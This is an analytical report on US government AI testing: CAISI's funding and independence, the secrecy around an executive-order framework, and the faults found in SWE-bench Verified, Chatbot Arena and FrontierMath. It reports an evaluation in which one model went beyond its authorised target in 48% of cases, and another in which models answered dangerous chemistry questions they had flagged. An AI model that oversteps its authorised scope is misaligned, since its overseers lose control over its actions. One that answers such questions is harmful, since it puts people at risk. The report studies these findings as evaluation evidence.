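More than a third of the requested increase would go to contracts, so the speed of federal purchasing affects the speed of testing. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, a sizeable purchase usually goes through these steps:

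- The unit describes what it needs and confirms that it has money available for it.
- A contracting officer looks for an existing government contract that covers the purchase.
- If there is none, the officer invites offers, compares them and awards a contract.
- For a cloud service that will hold government data, the agency also needs a security authorization, normally through FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud products.

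These steps suit servers, which an agency can order well before it needs them. They are harder to use for API credits, because the model the agency most wants to test may not exist when it signs the contract, and a newly released service may not have security approval yet. Expert contractors, like employees, may have ties to AI developers, since a company that can write a good hacking test may also work for them.

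CAISI avoids much of the procurement process when it tests models before release, because developers provide access under agreements and the government does not have to buy a product. CAISI can also share work with other agencies. IFP expects departments with expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to help write the tests in those areas, so CAISI would not have to hire its own specialists.

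The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 shows how quickly an agency can lose a product it relies on. According to Mitchell, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The effects were uneven. In April the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the label, while the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access weeks after the model's release. In June parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, according to a Nextgov/FCW headline.

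The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month were a separate matter. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the government was lifting them.

CAISI kept working with Anthropic during this period and checked Fable 5's new safety filter. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and had its own agreement with the company, which probably protected its work from the Pentagon's decision. A tester that depended on a Pentagon contract might have lost access to the model when officials most needed to know what it could do.

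### Proposals for more money and staff

The most direct remedy is a larger appropriation. IFP wants the administration to request about $84 million for fiscal 2028, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have authorized $100 million. The main objection is that nobody knows the right amount, as Obernolte conceded when he withdrew the amendment. A unit of CAISI's size would also struggle to spend five times its budget well in one year, since it would have to find well over 100 qualified people. Appropriating the money in steps, such as $27 million first and a larger sum once the posts are filled, would reduce that risk.

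The administration could expand CAISSI without Congress by moving money within NIST. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account, which it puts at roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible. NIST's own figures for 2026 show $843.9 million for laboratory programmes, with most of the rest of the account going to projects that Congress chose. If 70% of the laboratory money is flexible, raising CAISSI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 12% of that flexible money. The laboratories already face a 14% cut under the 2027 request, and the House's proposal gives them slightly less. Programmes such as the face recognition tests could lose funding to the expansion.

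The Commerce Department also has a fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for servers or a large one-off test, but it is poorly suited to paying permanent staff. Other agencies could pay CAISSI for evaluations or lend it staff, though IFP regards these as piecemeal measures that would not sustain even the limited version.

The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships and partnerships at CAISSI. Private donors can move faster than Congress and pay for things that federal rules make difficult. But AI developers are among the most likely donors, and a developer-funded fellowship would give a tester the kind of tie that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent. The foundation could limit this problem by refusing money from companies whose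 models CAISSI tests, or by pooling donations so that no company can choose what its money supports. IFP expects appropriations to pay for the core work.

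## Independence, publication and what a government result changes

A tester that takes no money from developers can still lose its neutrality to the government that employs it. NIST's reputation as a neutral referee rests on five practices in its older tests:

- It has no product that competes with those it tests.
- It publishes the rules beforehand, down to the time limit for comparing two faces.
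- It applies the same rules to everyone, so a newcomer and a market leader both wait four months between face recognition submissions.
- It publishes the results whoever loses, and face recognition vendors must accept this before they enter.
- It does not endorse the winner.

Each practice removes a reason to distrust the results. For example, if NIST picked the false match rate for its tables after seeing the scores, it could choose one that favoured a particular vendor. If it published only some results, buyers could not tell whether a missing vendor had done badly or never entered.

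Most of these practices are administrative choices that officials can reverse. They can classify a test plan, examine one company more closely than another, or withhold a report, as reportedly happened with the results of ARIA's red-teaming event in 2024. The first practice is also less reassuring for frontier models. The US government doesn't sell a chatbot, but it buys AI from companies whose models it tests, and it wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Its comparisons of the two countries' models are therefore more convincing when a foreign agency such as UK AISI gets a similar result.

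### The order, the pause and the reports that still appeared

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies the leading role in testing models' hacking abilities. The text in the Federal Register requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can offer those models to the government for up to 30 days of testing. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISSI, then called CAISI. It also does not authorize compulsory licences for new models.

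A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, first reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing for the government's own use. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the pause.

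On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Budd asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He welcomed the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. The letter relies on the Journal's story, so it does not independently confirm the pause.

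Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the wording is ambiguous. The order provides for sharing "as appropriate" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which may refer only to the threshold for covered models.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on 23 July, so the pause was either temporary or incomplete. Both reports assess Chinese models and use American ones only for comparison, so officials may have held back only reports on American models. If so, CAISI was no longer treating developers equally, because only foreign companies risked a critical public report from the US government.

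### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the process for measuring hacking abilities but not the framework. The official said the framework was not published because the government does not have to broadcast everything unclassified.

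Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had commented on a draft. The next day, officials showed the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely on memory, as Axios reported. The public therefore knows the contents only from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that:

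- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.
- The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log their access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

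Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which would reduce the risk of testing an early checkpoint that later training changes. Excluding open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. The government can download an open-weight model after release, but by then so can everyone else, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A review before release is therefore at least as useful for an open-weight model as for a closed one. In practice, though, many leading open-weight models come from China, and an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thought a voluntary American scheme was never the right tool for those.

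On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why CAISI had lost two directors, removed details of its testing agreements from its website and been unable to publish assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate", but the letter cites press reports that CAISI's latest assessments left the subject out. Khanna requested answers by 1 September.

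That day Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later refused in a letter to release key documents.

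### Closer ties to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information's source, a White House official, blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to the people who make AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit six months earlier.

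On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The story also said CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the unit. The October and November accounts come from people with different interests but agree that control was moving towards the White House. They are weaker evidence of how the new arrangement works day to day, and neither describes an official changing a test result.

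Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise CAISSI's decisions, or that the unit might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others expected closeness to the president to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because even an independent tester has little effect if nobody consults it. While CAISI was firmly inside the Commerce Department, it had a small budget and, in Transformer's judgement, officials had sidelined it.

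UK AISI's experience suggests that a tester can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director. UK AISI released its hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same summer that CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing. The power to block results that embarrass the government or a favoured company is therefore a greater danger than close ties themselves. A published rule requiring the tester to release its main findings by a fixed date would limit this power, though a government could still break the rule.

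### The case for secrecy

The administration has not explained its secrecy in detail. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether national security was the reason or officials did not want outside advice. Still, there are some good reasons to keep parts of a test secret.

Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose which model to use and to get past its safeguards. The reported pause came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Secrecy also protects the test, because published tasks get into training data. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could tune its model to score just below it and avoid review.

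Developers may also be more open with a government that keeps their secrets. The order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and nondisclosure when a company hands over an unreleased model. Face recognition vendors tolerate public results because their customers look for them. But a leading AI developer can sell its product without a government score, so it could withdraw from a voluntary scheme in response to an embarrassing report.

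These reasons justify hiding test items, some technical details and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the general rules or the overall result. NIST has kept its face photographs secret for years while publishing its procedures and every vendor's error rates. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results without including instructions for the attack.

Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become targets.

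### The case against secrecy

Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no technically qualified outsider can catch errors. This is a serious concern because even careful testers make mistakes. Outsiders can allow for the setup mistake in Zero Energy only because UK AISI disclosed it. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, a developer might have to accept the decision without seeing the evidence.

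The Federation proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They could check a classified test without making it public, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. However, the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

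Secrecy also leaves everyone else without a common baseline. A hospital choosing between two models, or an allied government deciding whether to allow one on its computers, has to rely on the developers' own tests or on private evaluators. Smaller developers may not know whether the framework applies to them. Semafor reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

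The criticism comes from both sides of the argument about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", according to Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Both complaints are about rules that outsiders cannot read, so publishing the framework would partly answer them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also attributes the lack of trust in the administration's oversight to its cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests, which publication would not address.

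### The Mythos and Fable decision

A NIST face recognition result can influence which product an agency buys. A government result on a frontier model might also delay its release, lead the developer to fix a fault or lead officials to restrict the model. CAISI cannot order any of these actions, because it has no legal power to require a developer to submit a model or to block its release.

The Commerce Department does have such power through export controls, which it used in June 2026 to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. CAISI is part of the same department and had apparently tested the model in question days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

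Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

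This account depends largely on anonymous sources and other outlets' reporting, and a test can influence a decision even if the tester is not present when it is made. But the government published no assessment that would let outsiders judge whether the danger justified the ban, or whether another company's model with the same abilities would have been treated the same way.

CAISI had a clearer role in Fable 5's return, when it checked the model's new safety filter. The question was narrow, and both sides could use the result. The larger decision also involved trade, politics and the administration's poor relations with Anthropic, which testing could not resolve.

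The episode also makes the August framework look less voluntary. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The order does not authorize a licensing requirement, but developers have now seen the government force a competitor's product off the market by other means. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance.

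### Findings in developers' system cards

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but its work is more visible to the public. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Developers that learn of a weakness before release can fix it, and readers of the card learn that an outside tester found it.

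The difference does not prove that CAISI found nothing. Its findings may have been classified, or it may have agreed not to disclose them. It also had a much smaller staff. A system card is an imperfect substitute for a government report because the developer writes it and can choose which findings to include and how to describe them. UK AISI's own publications provide a partial check on the developer's account.

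According to Transformer, UK AISI also has more influence inside its government. It contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use its results in their own decisions. An evaluator without legal powers can therefore have some effect if developers and officials choose to listen, but it cannot compel them to act if they ignore it.

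### Powers proposed in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISSI's existing role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline or abolish the unit. It also calls for a study of whether CAISSI should leave NIST and have more authority, but it would not give CAISSI a veto over releases.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further. It would move CAISSI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and CAISSI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, so CAISSI's main power would be over the auditors.

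Some proposals would make testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, cited by the Congressional Research Service, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. As of early December, according to Transformer, a revised version would have let the government block dangerous models but did not include binding federal safety standards. Neither bill had become law.

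If a government tester could block releases, its results would matter much more, and companies would have a stronger reason to challenge or lobby it. An agency with that power would need published criteria and an appeals process, because a mistake could keep a safe product off the market or let a dangerous one through. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already runs crash tests on cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, so manufacturers and buyers can see the evidence behind the rules.

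## Who sets the benchmarks now: developers, universities and private evaluators

Frontier models have no official score comparable to the government crash test results that car makers quote. When developers launch a model, they mostly report results on tests that universities, companies and non-profits built, along with some of their own.

### From a common referee to downloadable datasets

Under the common task method, NIST was the referee. In much of machine learning, researchers came instead to download a public dataset, test their own systems on it and report their own scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), traces the field's main benchmarks from shared tests such as TREC to ImageNet for images and GLUE for language.

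A student can download a dataset and start at once, with no registration or deadline. This convenience encourages people to use data for purposes far from the original one. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers treat datasets, cites the historian Joanna Radin on diabetes records from Pima Indians, which researchers took from a repository at the University of California, Irvine, and used thousands of times as a toy problem for classification algorithms. Owners also lose control of their datasets once people can download them. One dataset was taken down in June 2019 after critical press coverage, but the following year people could still download copies and were publishing papers that used it.

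Bernard Koch and colleagues found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that researchers working on a given task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the popular ones came mainly from a few elite institutions. Those institutions had no public mandate, but their choices influenced what other researchers counted as progress.

### The tests in a launch announcement

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a flagship model in September 2026, cites about a dozen tests. These seven have builders who are easy to identify:

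| Test | Task | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known software flaws | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer through its screen | A team led from the University of Hong Kong |
| Mind2Web | Complete tasks on websites | Researchers at Ohio State University |
| Terminal-Bench | Work through typed commands | Stanford University and the Laude Institute |
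| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | Epoch AI, which OpenAI paid to produce the original FrontierMath |
| A test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope | Face a very hard or impossible task | OpenAI |

None of the seven benchmarks came from a government evaluator. Three are already nearly useless for measuring further progress, because GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. The best ExploitBench score in CAISI's July report had been 57%.

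Developers have the staff, money and early model access to build a test faster than anyone else when something goes wrong with their own models. OpenAI wrote its scope test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But a developer has an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have published a bad one.

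Developers have similar freedom when they choose among other people's tests. In Anthropic's comparison for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one of the two models led on 13 of the 15 lines (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Several lines had no score for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable scored 49.1% and Carbon 41.1%, but Fable ran at a higher "effort" setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. Fable's average cost per task was $6.72 at its High setting and $44.70 at Max, where it scored lower than at the setting just below.

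Cognition, which owns the FrontierCode benchmark, sells a coding agent called Devin that runs on other companies' models. It therefore has good reason to want an accurate test of coding ability, but it also does business with companies whose models it ranks.

University researchers usually publish their data and methods, so others can find mistakes. Their main handicap is the cost of running the newest models. Artificial Analysis, a private evaluator, reports in *GPT-6 Astra (max)* that it spent $3,013 running GPT-6 Astra on the nine tests in its overall index. Testing 20 such models once each would cost about $60,000, a lot for an academic group that also has to pay people to write the questions.

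Private evaluators have the money and skill to keep up with releases, and their scoring decisions can change a ranking. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators accepted these substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Accepting or excluding the substitute answers is defensible, since a customer might have the substitute switched on or off, but readers need to know which scoring rule the evaluator used.

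### How OpenAI revised and then dropped a university benchmark

SWE-bench began in 2023 as a project led from Princeton University. It uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the repairs that programmers made. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair. Its solution must pass hidden tests that failed before the original repair, and must not break anything that already worked.

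OpenAI found that some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions, so the benchmark could make models look weaker than they were. This also mattered for safety. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard item in launch announcements. A more accurate test would raise the scores that OpenAI could advertise, but it would also bring its models closer to a higher risk rating.

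In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI sorted the faulty tasks from its audit of 138 into three groups:

- 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.
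- 18.8% had tests that were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, while the tests checked repairs to three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

Some of these tasks required information that models were not given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought on one of them, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a particular setting, which the hidden tests required.

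OpenAI was an interested party, since a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, held the record of 80.9%. Still, the evidence is good, because OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the public tasks and reported contamination in its own model as well as in its competitors'. The audit would have been too expensive for most university groups.

Other evaluators kept using the benchmark. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its 500 tasks, and CAISI used 489 in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. If the roughly 82 faulty tasks were all impossible, a model that hadn't seen the solutions could score at most about 84% on the full set. CAISI measured 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. A strong model might guess what some faulty tests require, and CAISI counts the share of test cases passed, which may give partial credit. But contamination could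 also explain these scores, so they are weak evidence of skill at repairing software.

OpenAI recommended a successor, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In under three years, the leading test of software repair had passed from a university to a developer to a data company, and no government body had made any of the decisions.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

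Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to estimate a rating for each model, and voters should prefer a model rated 100 points above another about 64% of the time. Users keep supplying new prompts, so there is no fixed test to memorise.

Singh and colleagues examined about two million contests held between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had entered many unreleased versions under false names and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten in the first quarter of 2025, and no academic laboratory had any.

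This practice can raise a published score in two ways. If a developer tests N versions whose measured scores have a standard deviation s, then

expected lead of the best version over the average ≈ c × s

where c is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Suppose 27 versions are identical and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The luckiest will appear about 20 points better than it is, and new votes after the release will gradually remove the error. If the versions really differ by a standard deviation of 40 points, the best will lead the average by about 80. Most of that lead will survive new votes, because the developer has found the version that voters like most.

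Arena, the company that now runs the site, replied that luck accounted for only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It regards the rest as real improvement and thinks it is good for a benchmark to help developers find their best model. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

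Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model in Arena's rankings twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer that can pick the higher score still gains four places, and many readers look only at the rank.

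The dispute over data is partly about definitions. Developers whose models appear in more contests see more of the prompts that users write. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put open models as a whole at 40.9%. The paper's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the total.

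Access to Arena data can help a developer substantially. When the researchers increased the data's share of a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that began investigating after its own model seemed to appear less often than its competitors'. Arena, which started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, depends on developers' cooperation and sells evaluations to them and other companies. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*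 (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response ignored the withdrawn versions, whose scores would have shown the public how well each developer was doing. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fix some of the problems. If Arena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also lists the models it has retired. But developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately, unlike vendors in NIST's face recognition tests.

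### The funder of FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by professional mathematicians, in November 2024. It kept most of the problems private to keep them out of models' training data, and the leading models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the work.

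Many of the mathematicians had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell contributors. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch arranged to check results on further problems that OpenAI had not seen.

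Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored about 10% in Epoch's test, but the model, the selection of problems and the computing allowance all differed from those in December. But even an honest company benefits from holding the answers, because it can tune each new version to the test and its competitors cannot.

The money also helped, because hard, original problems are expensive and FrontierMath might have been much smaller without a rich sponsor. Epoch could have kept most of that benefit and avoided most of the suspicion by naming the sponsor at the start and reporting scores on the unseen problems separately. Separate scores would also make OpenAI's 98% on Tier 4 more convincing.

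### Governments as users and partners

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 relied heavily on other people's tests. Its nine capability benchmarks came from these sources:

- OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience.
- Researchers at New York University built GPQA, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench.
- CAISI assembled four others from existing problems. Three used student mathematics contests, and one used hacking puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University.
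- CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it.

CAISI, an American agency, was thus using two OpenAI tests to compare OpenAI's models with Chinese ones. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on both. But OpenAI knows these tests better than its competitors do, and CAISI cannot remove that advantage by running them carefully.

CAISI's PortBench shows what a government gains from having its own hidden test. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, but by 19 points on PortBench, where CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai could not have prepared for PortBench because it had never seen the test. CAISI also has its own private tests of safeguards and agent hijacking.

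A government can also commission expertise it lacks. In February 2025 CAISSI, then still the AI Safety Institute, agreed to do joint research with Scale AI. Their first benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. The government picked the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models.

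The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best model about 67%. They often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The researchers expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. Earlier chemistry tests used openly harmful requests, which would not have revealed this.

Scale has kept the DualChem data private, so developers should not be able to train on it. But this means outsiders have to trust Scale, which also sells human-labelled data to model developers. Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. DualChem is therefore a government-backed benchmark rather than a government-run evaluation. CAISSI could make it government-run by holding the questions and testing the models itself.

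The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, organises broad tests of language models. In 2024 it launched a safety benchmark with an alliance of companies and institutes. Leading Chinese developers belong to the alliance, so the arrangement resembles DualChem more than NIST's face recognition tests. Still, it suggests that a government can set the agenda for testing general-purpose models without doing all the work itself.

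### Whether to build tests or audit them

IFP argues that industry already does general capability tests very well, so CAISI should put most of its effort into national security. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make the decisions, while Scale could build tests in any field it wanted. Scale would profit from this division of labour, but there is a good case for it.

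An agency could have caught the main faults in all three cases without writing any test items. It would have had to check the answer key for SWE-bench Verified, and to ask, for Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath, how many versions each developer had tried, who had paid and who held the answers. Such audits are affordable. In OpenAI's audit, six engineers each reviewed 138 tasks, for a total of 828 reviews. If each review took two hours, the work would fill about 80% of one person's year and cost about $280,000 at the staff rate in IFP's model. An agency could also keep some of a benchmark's items secret and run them itself, as NIST plans to do with outside data in AITE.

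However, auditing existing tests cannot supply missing ones. Companies build tests that customers want or that make good publicity, and universities build what they can afford. Few of them have a reason to spend months simulating a well-defended network, as UK AISI did with outside help for Zero Energy. Only people with security clearances can write tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. An agency that never builds tests would also struggle to hire people who can recognise a bad one. Three experienced reviewers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed its faults.

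In a footnote, IFP says it wants CAISI to keep running and reviewing general tests as an independent check. PortBench suggests that a few private ones may be enough. The best use of a small budget is probably to build tests for security risks, keep one or two hidden general tests to check developers' claims, and audit the outside benchmarks that officials rely on most.

CAISI cannot force a private evaluator to open its records. But benchmark owners like to have the government as a user, so CAISI could press for disclosure by refusing to use a test unless its owner reveals who funds it, which developers have seen the answers, and how many model versions each developer has tried.
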